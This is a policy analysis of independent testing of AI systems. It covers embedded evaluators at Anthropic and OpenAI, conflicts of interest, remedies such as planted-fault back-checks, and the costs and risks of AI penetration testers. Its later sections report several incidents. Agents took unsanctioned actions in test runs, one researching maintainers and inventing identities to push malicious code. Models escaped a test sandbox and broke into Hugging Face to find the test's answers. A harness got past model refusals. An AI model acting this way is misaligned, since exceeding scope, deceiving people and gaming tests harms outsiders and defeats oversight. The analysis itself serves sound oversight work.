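Two model developers recently published terms for evaluators who work inside their offices. The evaluators examine the developers' models, training and internal safeguards rather than the agents that customers deploy, but the terms address the same conflict of interest.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. One of Anthropic's criteria is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provides the team's equipment and workspace and can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. But Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, according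 to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR is funded by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it relies heavily on free access to their models. Its income therefore doesn't depend on favourable findings, but its access might. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Gyges adds that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR itself discloses, and that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. Both objections are fair, and they can apply even to a tester that refuses its client's money.

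The arrangement's first large test was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much of the assessment they still have to take on trust.

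OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

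Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project. The project's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bar Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
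| Size or length | Six staff | Six weeks | Six staff for four months |
| Access | "Employee-like" | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and past test records | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| What the developer may redact | Non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
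| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions and unconfirmed statements limit the conclusions |

Critics think OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

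A tester that might one day sell itself to its client also has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to stay on good terms even if it charges nothing for the test. For example, Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

A deployer could easily write several of these terms into its contract with a commercial tester. The tester could list every request for access that the insurer refused. A regulator might learn more from an entry such as "the insurer did not let us test the payment tool" than from a long list of failed attacks. The insurer could agree that it won't remove a finding for being embarrassing and that its board will receive the full report. It would still need time to make repairs before outsiders read the report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes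 principles in which OpenAI asks for the same.

Keeping drafts would also help. When METR (2026) updated its review of an Anthropic risk report in May, it published both versions and described the differences. If testers of deployed agents had to keep their drafts as well as their final reports for the regulator, a client could not hide a bad assessment by leaving it in draft.

Donors support METR because they worry about the most advanced AI systems, and they are unlikely to pay for tests of the AI agents used by thousands of insurance brokers. Most deployers will have to pay their testers, so remedies for the conflict of interest have to work under that arrangement.

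### Comparing the remedies

Auditors in Gujarat failed to report most violations even though three common remedies were in place before the experiment began. The regulator certified auditors and could strike them off for false reports, an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors sent their reports to the regulator as well as the factory.

| Remedy | Evidence | Difficulty for tests of agents |
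|---|---|---|
| Accreditation of testers | Did not prevent false reports in Gujarat | Checks a tester's skill more easily than its honesty |
| Rotation | Gujarat's three-year limit was not enough, but returning factory auditors report fewer violations | Each new tester has to learn the system |
| Direct reporting to the regulator | Did not prevent false reports in Gujarat | Gives the client more reason to want a mild report |
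| Assignment by the regulator | Part of the successful package | The assigned tester may lack the right skills |
| Pooled fees | Part of the successful package | Systems vary too much for one flat fee |
| Back-checks | Part of the successful package | Two honest teams can find different faults |

The first three are the easiest to add to a law because the firm can still choose and pay its tester, as it does under DORA and New York City's hiring law. Accreditation could raise the quality of tests even if it did not make testers more honest, since *Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014) finds that experienced and highly trained auditors are the most stringent. Direct reporting would stop a client from withholding a bad report.

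Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change their financial auditors regularly, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not include the rule. Rotating the testers of an AI agent would bring in new ideas for attacks. However, a regulator should not assume that a returning team has become lenient because it reports fewer faults, since the tested firm may have repaired the ones the team found last time.

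Random assignment is harder to transfer to AI testing. Any competent auditor can take a standard sample of waste water, but a tester who specialises in websites may be little use for testing an AI agent that handles insurance claims. A regulator could draw at random from a shortlist of testers with experience of agents that make payments. The insurer would need a right to object to the chosen tester for stated reasons, much as OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

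The regulator could pay these testers from a levy on deployers. The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for their own fund, so the experiment doesn't show whether firms would accept a levy. A fixed daily rate, with the number of days depending on the agent's powers, would suit agents better than one fee for every test. It would also set a minimum price. In Gujarat, low prices were a sign that auditors had skipped the work, and a full human-led test of a claims agent that costs no more than an overnight scan should raise the same suspicion.

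Back-checks could catch careless testers even where firms still choose who tests them. If a regulator rechecks a random 20% of tests, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of rechecking at least one of ten worthless reports from the same tester. But deciding which reports are worthless is difficult. Suppose the first tester reports 12 faults in the claims agent and a second team finds ten, of which only six are on the first tester's list. The first tester missed four faults and the second team missed six, though both may have been diligent and honest.

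One solution is to secretly change something and see whether the person being monitored reports the change, as Rahman (2012) suggests in a theoretical paper cited by Duflo and colleagues. A regulator could plant five faults in a copy of an agent and send it to testers as an ordinary job. Suppose a diligent tester has an 80% chance of finding each fault and a careless one has a 20% chance, independently of the others. If the regulator investigated everyone who found two or fewer, it would investigate 94% of the careless testers and 6% of the diligent ones. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and the tester must not be able to tell that the job is a trap.

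A planted fault would not show whether a real client had narrowed the scope of its test, so the regulator would still have to read the tester's list of refused requests. The experiment tested back-checks only as part of a package, so it is unclear how well they would work if firms still chose their own testers. The threat of losing accreditation would presumably help.

### Internal and external testers

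Firms that prefer to use their own staff argue, often correctly, that insiders know the system better. The insurer's engineers know that the agent can edit bank details, which a newcomer might take days to discover, and they can test it again after every update. Von Arx's complaint about OpenAI supports the point, because she wants evaluators to interview employees so that employees can point out what the evaluators have missed.

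But familiarity can also make a fault hard to see. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has far more security expertise than most deployers. The example shows that even an expert internal team can miss faults that an outsider with good access can find. It doesn't prove that outsiders are better, since Anthropic's own staff might have found as many in three more weeks.

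Employees depend on the firm for their pay and jobs, so they are not independent by the definition used here. How much this matters may depend on whom they work for inside the firm. Griffin and Tang, in another 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues cite, compared two teams at one credit rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued them. By loose analogy, security staff who report to the insurer's board might be franker about the claims agent than an outside firm hired by the head of claims. But staff who set the agent's permissions should not test them.

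The argument for internal testing also does little for a small broker, which has no internal team. A large insurer could use both kinds of tester, as DORA allows, with its own staff testing after each change and outsiders testing less often. OpenAI describes its outside evaluations as a supplement to its own and lets the outside teams apply their own methods. The insurer could likewise have outsiders attack the claims agent for the first few days without seeing the internal team's results. It could then share those results and let the outsiders question the engineers, so that the outsiders can spend the remaining days looking for what both teams have missed.

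## What testing costs, who can do it, and the risks of the tests

An ordinary penetration test costs a few thousand pounds, and a threat-led test of a large financial firm costs several hundred thousand euros. Human-led tests of AI agents probably cost something in between. A law requiring them would be worthwhile only if the harm they prevented outweighed both the money spent on them and any harm they caused.

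### Prices

Official estimates of testing costs can be far too low. The US health department proposed yearly penetration tests in *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (Federal Register, 2025). It estimated that a test would take 2 to 10 hours at $120 an hour, or $240 to $1,200. The testing company Secure Ideas objects in its *Solicited Public Comment on HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* that the work takes much longer and costs more per hour.

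Secure Ideas would gain from a larger budget for testing, but other vendors' prices support its objection. Cyphere, which sells tests in the UK, puts a standard network test at £5,000 to £15,000 and the daily rate for accredited testers at £1,200 to £1,500. The department's highest figure is less than the price of one day's testing at that rate. SecuritySenses' *Reviewing Penetration Test Pricing In 2025* gives a similar range for the UK and EU, from a few thousand pounds to well over £20,000.

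In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Health Providers Fret Over Cost of Cybersecurity in Privacy Rule* (2026) reported fears that the health department's rule, which was still not final, could cost billions. Testing is only one of many duties in the proposal, so that figure is weak evidence of what a testing mandate would cost.

Financial firms consulted before the EU adopted DORA put the cost of a threat-led test at €250,000 to €500,000. EU supervisory authorities estimated it at 0.1% to 0.3% of a firm's technology budget. Even at 0.3%, a €250,000 test implies a technology budget of about €83 million, far more than a small broker would have. The officials who follow each test are an extra cost.

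A common rule can also save money. Before DORA, a financial firm working in several EU countries could face two to five similar tests. If every country accepts the result of a single test, the firm saves between €250,000 (by avoiding one cheap test) and €2 million (by avoiding four expensive ones). A shared standard would also save money for an insurer whose business clients each demanded their own test of its claims agent.

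There seems to be no official estimate yet of what a human-led test of an AI agent costs, but the daily rates allow a rough one. Two accredited testers working for ten days would cost £24,000 to £30,000. Cyphere charges another £2,000 to £5,000 for a retest after repairs, for a total of £26,000 to £35,000, or about $34,000 to $46,000 at $1.30 to the pound. The insurer would also have to build a copy of its agent with invented customers, answer the testers' questions and pay for repairs.

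### The supply of testers

Nobody appears to have counted the people qualified to test AI agents. DORA makes an exception for cases where no fully qualified provider is available, which suggests regulators expected shortages even in conventional testing. Almost 2,000 people took part in the 2025 competition to hijack agents, so many people probably have some of the skills. But perhaps few have the insurance, references and knowledge of a client's industry that a regulator would want.

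A broad mandate could quickly create demand for many testers. In a hypothetical case where 10,000 deployers each needed 20 days of testing a year, and each tester could spend 150 days a year on client work, the mandate would require about 1,300 full-time testers. A law that suddenly created that much demand would raise prices and bring in weaker testers. Legislators could reduce these effects by applying the mandate first to the agents that can do the most harm.

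Experienced testers vary greatly in how many weaknesses they find. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend up to ten hours attacking a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Every tester found at least one critical weakness, but their totals ranged from three to 13 valid findings. Together they found 49 different weaknesses, so no tester found more than about a quarter of them. Most of the weaknesses appeared in only one or two testers' reports.

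Most commercial tests last one to two weeks, so each tester would have time to find more. Still, the results suggest that an insurer might learn more from two testers with different backgrounds than from one who works twice as long.

### When a test is worth its price

Suppose the insurer has a 5% yearly chance of a serious incident involving its claims agent, and that such an incident would cost everyone affected a total of $4 million. The insurer would bear 40% of that loss, and customers and other outsiders would bear the rest. A test and the resulting repairs cost $40,000 and cut the risk by 30% for a year. All these figures are illustrative. The test then prevents an expected loss of

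0.05 × 0.30 × $4,000,000 = $60,000.

The insurer's share is 40% of this, or $24,000. The test is worth $20,000 more than it costs to society as a whole, but the insurer would lose $16,000 by paying for it. Left to itself, the insurer will not test, so a mandate would bring about a worthwhile test that would not otherwise happen. (A subsidy of a little over $16,000 would have the same effect, as would a liability rule that made the insurer bear more than two-thirds of the loss.)

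If the same test cuts the risk by only 10%, it prevents an expected loss of $20,000. A mandate would then waste $20,000 per firm each year.

With these figures, the test is worthwhile for society if it cuts the risk by more than 20%, but for the insurer only if it cuts the risk by more than 50%. A mandate helps only if the reduction is between those two levels. If the reduction is smaller, the mandate forces firms to buy a test that costs more than it is worth, and if it is larger, they would have bought the test anyway. No study has measured how far testing reduces the risk for deployers of AI agents, so a legislator would have to guess the most important number in this calculation.

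This calculation supports a mandate limited to dangerous agents. If testing cut the risk by 30% at half the firms covered by a law and by 10% at the other half, the average benefit would be $40,000 per firm, the same as the cost of the test, and the law would have no net benefit. For an agent whose worst likely incident would cost $400,000, the expected yearly loss is only $20,000, so a $40,000 test would cost more than it saved even if it removed the risk completely.

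### AI as the tester

AI systems can now do much of a penetration tester's work, which could change the price considerably. Lin and colleagues compared their ten professionals with several AI agents on the same network. They built one of these agents, ARTEMIS, a harness in which a supervising model directs many smaller agents at once. They scored each participant on how difficult and serious its findings were.

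The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten human professionals. It cost $59 an hour to run, and nine of its 11 reports were valid. The other version cost $18 an hour and beat half of the professionals, but only six of its 11 reports were valid. Most existing AI tools did worse. OpenAI's Codex, for instance, stopped in under 20 minutes and beat only two of the professionals.

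Lin and colleagues compare these costs with the average salary of an American penetration tester, about $60 an hour. A deployer that buys its tests pays far more, since Cyphere's lowest daily rate for accredited testers works out at £150 an hour over an eight-hour day. But the running costs leave out supervision. A researcher watched the AI agents at all times, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. Paying even one supervisor $60 an hour would double the cost of the better version of ARTEMIS.

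People and AI agents also missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page that ARTEMIS could not use properly. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page. When the researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once. So an insurer might get better results from an AI tester by telling it to concentrate on changes to bank details.

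Ten people and a handful of AI runs are too few for a firm ranking. The university's staff also knew about the test and let through some actions they would normally have blocked. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones are much stronger.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both of these OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the quickest of which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That result implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above roughly 78% on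 that network. At the median cost, a firm could pay for almost 240 runs with $40,000.

However, the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was trying to stop them, and an error in the setup gave them a head start. A real company would be harder to break into, and an ordinary customer would not get the same help from the public version of the model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also found limits in tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest, "elite" ones. An AI tester could therefore miss faults that the most skilled attackers would find.

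In these tests, AI attacked networks rather than sending forged invoices to a claims agent. But the automated attackers described earlier already do the latter, and the same fall in price should apply to them.

Criminals can use cheap AI attackers too. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded to the institute's results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. If attacks become cheaper, the insurer's yearly chance of an incident may rise, which would make a test more valuable. The table repeats the earlier calculation, assuming that an AI test costs $5,000, including a specialist's time to check the findings, and that the chance of an incident has tripled to 15%. Both figures are also invented.

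| Situation | Cut in risk | Total benefit | Insurer's benefit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led test | 30% | $60,000 | $24,000 | $40,000 | Worthwhile, but the insurer would not buy it |
| Weak human-led test | 10% | $20,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 | A waste of money |
| AI test | 10% | $20,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 | Worthwhile, and the insurer would buy it |
| Human-led test, tripled risk | 30% | $180,000 | $72,000 | $40,000 | Worthwhile, and the insurer would buy it |
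| Weak human-led test, tripled risk | 10% | $60,000 | $24,000 | $40,000 | Worthwhile, but the insurer would not buy it |

Small firms can afford cheap AI tests, which removes one objection to a mandate. But the low price also weakens the case for a mandate, because a sensible firm would buy a $5,000 test for its own benefit.

AI tests may make the human-led test not worth its price. Suppose the insurer runs the AI test first, which reduces its yearly risk from 5% to 4.5%. If the AI has already found the easy faults, human testers might cut the remaining risk by only 20%. Their work would then prevent an expected loss of 0.045 × 0.20 × $4,000,000 = $36,000, slightly less than its price. A law written in 2026 that required human testers could therefore become wasteful within a few years, though a large rise in attacks would make human testing more worthwhile.

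### When a test causes damage

Penetration tests have always carried some risk. Lin and colleagues explain that a large scan of a network can overload important services, and that attacks on a database can alter or delete its contents. A tester who proves that a customer file is exposed may end up with a copy of it. In their study, the researchers therefore banned destructive actions, phishing and any contact with systems outside an agreed list. Monitors could stop an AI agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. They saw no agent leave the agreed scope.

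More capable models have since done so. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports on 122 cyber test runs by the AI Security Institute between 25 and 28 July. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents using GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

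OpenAI had disclosed a more serious incident on 21 July. During a cyber test, its models exploited an unknown flaw in the test's infrastructure and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. In a third case, made public on 6 August, a setup mistake in a test run by Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in another organisation's service.

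OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at respecting the boundaries of a task, but Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests still found violations.

The institute gave its agents internet access and disabled some of the developers' safeguards, so its results do not describe ordinary commercial use. They may be a better guide to AI penetration testing, which also needs a model that will carry out attacks and can connect to its target. About 8% of the institute's runs included an unsanctioned action. If that rate applied to an insurer's tests and the runs were independent, there would be an 82% chance of at least one unsanctioned action in 20 runs.

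A comparison of costs and benefits should include accidents of this kind. The human-led test in the first row of the table is worth $20,000 more than it costs, and a 2% chance that it does $1 million of damage to an outsider would cancel that benefit. The insurer might not pay for the damage either, so a law that required AI testing could create a new harm to outsiders even though it was meant to reduce another.

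A deployer can lower the danger by having an AI tester work on a copy of its agent, on a network cut off from the internet. The Hugging Face breach shows that such isolation can fail, so someone should still watch the run and be able to stop it. A rule could require such supervision for any AI-run test with access to live systems, though this would make those tests more expensive.

AI testers are themselves vulnerable to prompt injection. An intruder already inside an insurer's network, for example, could plant instructions telling the tester to ignore a stolen account. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examines the security of AI penetration-testing agents and compares their guardrails. The insurer should ask about an AI tester's security and guardrails before giving it a password.

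The test report is also a risk, because a thief could use it to redirect claim payments until the insurer's engineers repair the agent. Lin and colleagues kept their recordings on encrypted servers with restricted access, and the university repaired every weakness before they published. A mandate makes reports harder to protect because it sends them to more people. If a regulator collected full reports from 5,000 insurers and brokers, one breach of its systems could expose the unrepaired faults of all of them. The regulator could instead ask for a summary and a repair plan, as authorities do under DORA, and inspect the full report at the firm when it needed to.

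### Permission to attack

Breaking into a computer system without the owner's permission is a crime in many countries. The insurer can authorise an attack on its own systems, but not on those of the cloud company, harness vendor or model developer whose servers its agent uses. In the university study, a published policy promised legal protection to testers who followed its rules, but they were not allowed to test the systems of outside vendors and cloud providers. The same exclusion would leave much of a typical AI agent untested.

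A tester may need the model developer's permission both to attack the model inside the insurer's agent and to use a model as the attacker. Developers have good reasons to be cautious about allowing a model to be used as the attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. A professional tester's account could easily look higher-risk because it sends so many requests for help with break-ins.

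In the 2025 study, two of the AI tools, Claude Code and a penetration-testing agent called MAPTA, refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and never refused, so Lin and colleagues conclude that its harness and prompts got past the refusals. A commercial tester could try the same approach, but might break the developer's terms by doing so. The terms wouldn't deter criminals who don't care about them, although the refusals presumably slow some of them down too.

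A law that required deployers to commission tests could also require developers and vendors to let accredited testers attack their part of a deployed agent, within an agreed scope and by a fixed deadline. Developers could check each tester's identity before relaxing any safeguards, and could insist on a separate copy of the service so that the test did not disturb other customers. If a developer still refused, a deployer such as an insurer should be able to meet its duty by testing everything else and recording the refusal. Otherwise it would have to break either the law or its contract.
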